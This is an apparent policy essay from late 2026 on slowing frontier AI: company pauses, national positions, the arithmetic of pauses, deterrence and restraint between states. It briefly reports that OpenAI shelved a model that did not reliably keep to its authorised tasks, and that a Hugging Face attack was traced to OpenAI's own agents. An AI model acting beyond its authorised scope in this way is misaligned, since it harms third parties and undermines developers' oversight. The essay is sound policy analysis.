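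Anthropic's own interests give more reason for caution. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. An agreement that keeps companies in their current positions costs the leader less than its followers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic's lobbyists had so far supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law. If Anthropic supports a strong bill in the next Congress, Bullock's suspicion of the company will look much less justified.

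### Pauses and promises

Several companies paused work or held back models in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

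On 30 November, Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions.

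| Company | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training in August, announced a wider pause in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | To resume the paused training only with better safeguards |
| Anthropic | Paused some training exercises, delayed its next model and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work | To move over 100 more staff, wait 14 days before using new models for capability research and campaign for a law |

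Neither company stopped developing AI. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the delay. By December, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at breaking into networks than its predecessor. Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects, so some of the progress it postponed may arrive faster in January.

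Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. But the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks loses nearly half of it if its rivals keep working. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by waiting, because only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready to start in November.

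Evaluators inside the company could check such claims. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. The blogger thezvi praises this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

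### Governments that could slow AI

President Trump rejected the September call because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is the dominance doctrine, and its weakness is that leads in AI have so far lasted months rather than years. If a lead did become permanent, though, even a short pause could be a disastrous mistake.

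China also showed little interest. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also stricter limits on its access to chips. Those limits make an American slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China less reason to join it.

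The US government has refused to slow the whole industry, but it has held back individual models, as it did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. It evidently accepts delays that it controls.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but if they passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

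Britain is trying to get an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
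- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the pace of AI development, so the compact would slow it only if a developer could not meet them and had to stop. The compact is still a proposal, although AISI is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

In September, Britain could have backed a more specific text, a declaration led by Finland that calls for mandatory tests before frontier models are released. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and Canada, but not the United States, China or Britain. The former minister Darren Jones suggested that Britain wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because AISI has special access to American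 models. A country that depends on another for information about AI may find it harder to press that country for stricter rules.

### What a three-month pause would buy

A pause gives every authority the same extra time to decide, but not every authority can use it. A legislature might need 39 months to pass a law, roughly what the EU's AI Act took, while a regulator might act under existing powers in three weeks. Three weeks is realistic for a prepared regulator, since the European AI Office issued its first binding requests for information within 27 days.

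If a company plans to start using a dangerous new model in two weeks, a three-month (13-week) pause would extend the time before deployment to 15 weeks.

| Authority | Time it needs | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature starting a new law | About 169 weeks | 167 weeks late | 154 weeks late |
| Regulator with existing powers | 3 weeks | 1 week late | 12 weeks to spare |

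The legislature would need 13 such three-month pauses in a row to cover its whole 39-month cycle. If it was already working on a law and was equally likely to be at any point in the process, the law would have about a one in 13 chance of passing during the pause. The pause would also reduce how far AI advances over a full cycle, though the advance would still be large. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows about 860-fold in 39 months, or about 510-fold if progress stops for three of them.

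The regulator, by contrast, goes from failure to success with 12 weeks to spare. It could use that time to reach a fairer decision by testing the model itself, hearing the company's reply and letting a judge examine the evidence. A short pause therefore helps a country far more if it has already passed a law giving its regulator the power to act. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block unsafe models, and the waiting period would give them time to do so.

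The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill avoids this problem because it would last until the rules were in place. It would also change who gains from delay. AI companies would want Congress to finish quickly, while members who wanted no advanced AI at all could prolong the pause by blocking the rules.

Pausing training would not give defenders more time against models that already exist. If open-weight models will match today's best closed models in four months, attackers will have that capability in four months even if the leading companies pause. A hospital would still have to fix its known weaknesses by then.

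### Deterrence and restraint between states

If states cannot agree to slow down, fear of each other might still hold them back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and could escalate to bombing data centres. Since every major power would expect this, none would try to race ahead.

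This deterrent works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance coming. Nuclear missiles and test explosions can be detected from outside a country, but a company can make large advances with better algorithms in a data centre that looks the same as before. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge OpenAI's progress with much less access to its systems. A government relying on that judgement might act only after its rival was already dominant, or act too early and risk a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary product.

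Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States, as the leading state, could reassure rivals by showing that it would not use AI to destroy other countries' independence even if it could. They doubt that AI will necessarily give the United States this power, but think that fear of it could lead a rival to attack first.

A promise by the United States to respect other countries' sovereignty would be enough only if breaking it were difficult or damaging for the country. The United States could make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would hurt its reputation. It could also write respect for sovereignty into the model specs of its AI, or change the rules on who can start a war. Some of the most effective measures would need technology that does not exist yet.

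The main difficulty is that an aggressive government would make the same promises. It could wait until its AI was overwhelmingly powerful and then break them, because the gains would far outweigh any damage to its reputation. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had that much power, or voters might replace it with a less restrained one.

Patell and Guest concede that restraint would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States would gain such power and wanted to use it. Real rivals are less certain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will achieve it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is 12.5%. If restraint halves the last probability, the risk falls to about 6%, which might be low enough to make a war look worse than waiting. The promise also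 only has to hold until the balance of power changes again, for example because China catches up.

Restraint would also have to cover private companies, since rivals may not distinguish them from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American national power.

### What each policy costs

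A company can limit misuse of its model by running it on its own computers, where it can record what customers do and cut off anyone who abuses it. But customers then depend on that company, and foreign users of Fable 5 lost access overnight. Releasing the weights permanently ends this dependence, but the release can't be undone. For dangerous capabilities, access through several competing companies is a reasonable compromise, because customers can switch suppliers and the companies can still close criminals' accounts.

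Secrecy protects AI models from theft but also makes companies harder to oversee. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive work to computers that very few people can reach, which should make theft harder. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, which depends on companies' cooperation. Forethought suggests that auditors could query confidential data through an AI system that cannot leak it. This would let them check a company without copying its secrets, provided someone outside the company had also checked the AI system.

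A pause sets developers back most when their rivals keep working. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If only American companies stopped for three months, the gap could shrink to between three and nine months. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable, and a three-month lead 1.7 times. The gap would shrink less if Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, because they would have fewer new ones to copy, and more if they do most of their own research.

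Anthropic's six-week delay takes little away from the United States' lead over China. A year-long pause could erase the whole lead, so a long pause makes sense for the United States only if China joins or if the danger is worse than falling behind. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, he has reasons besides China for objecting to a pause.
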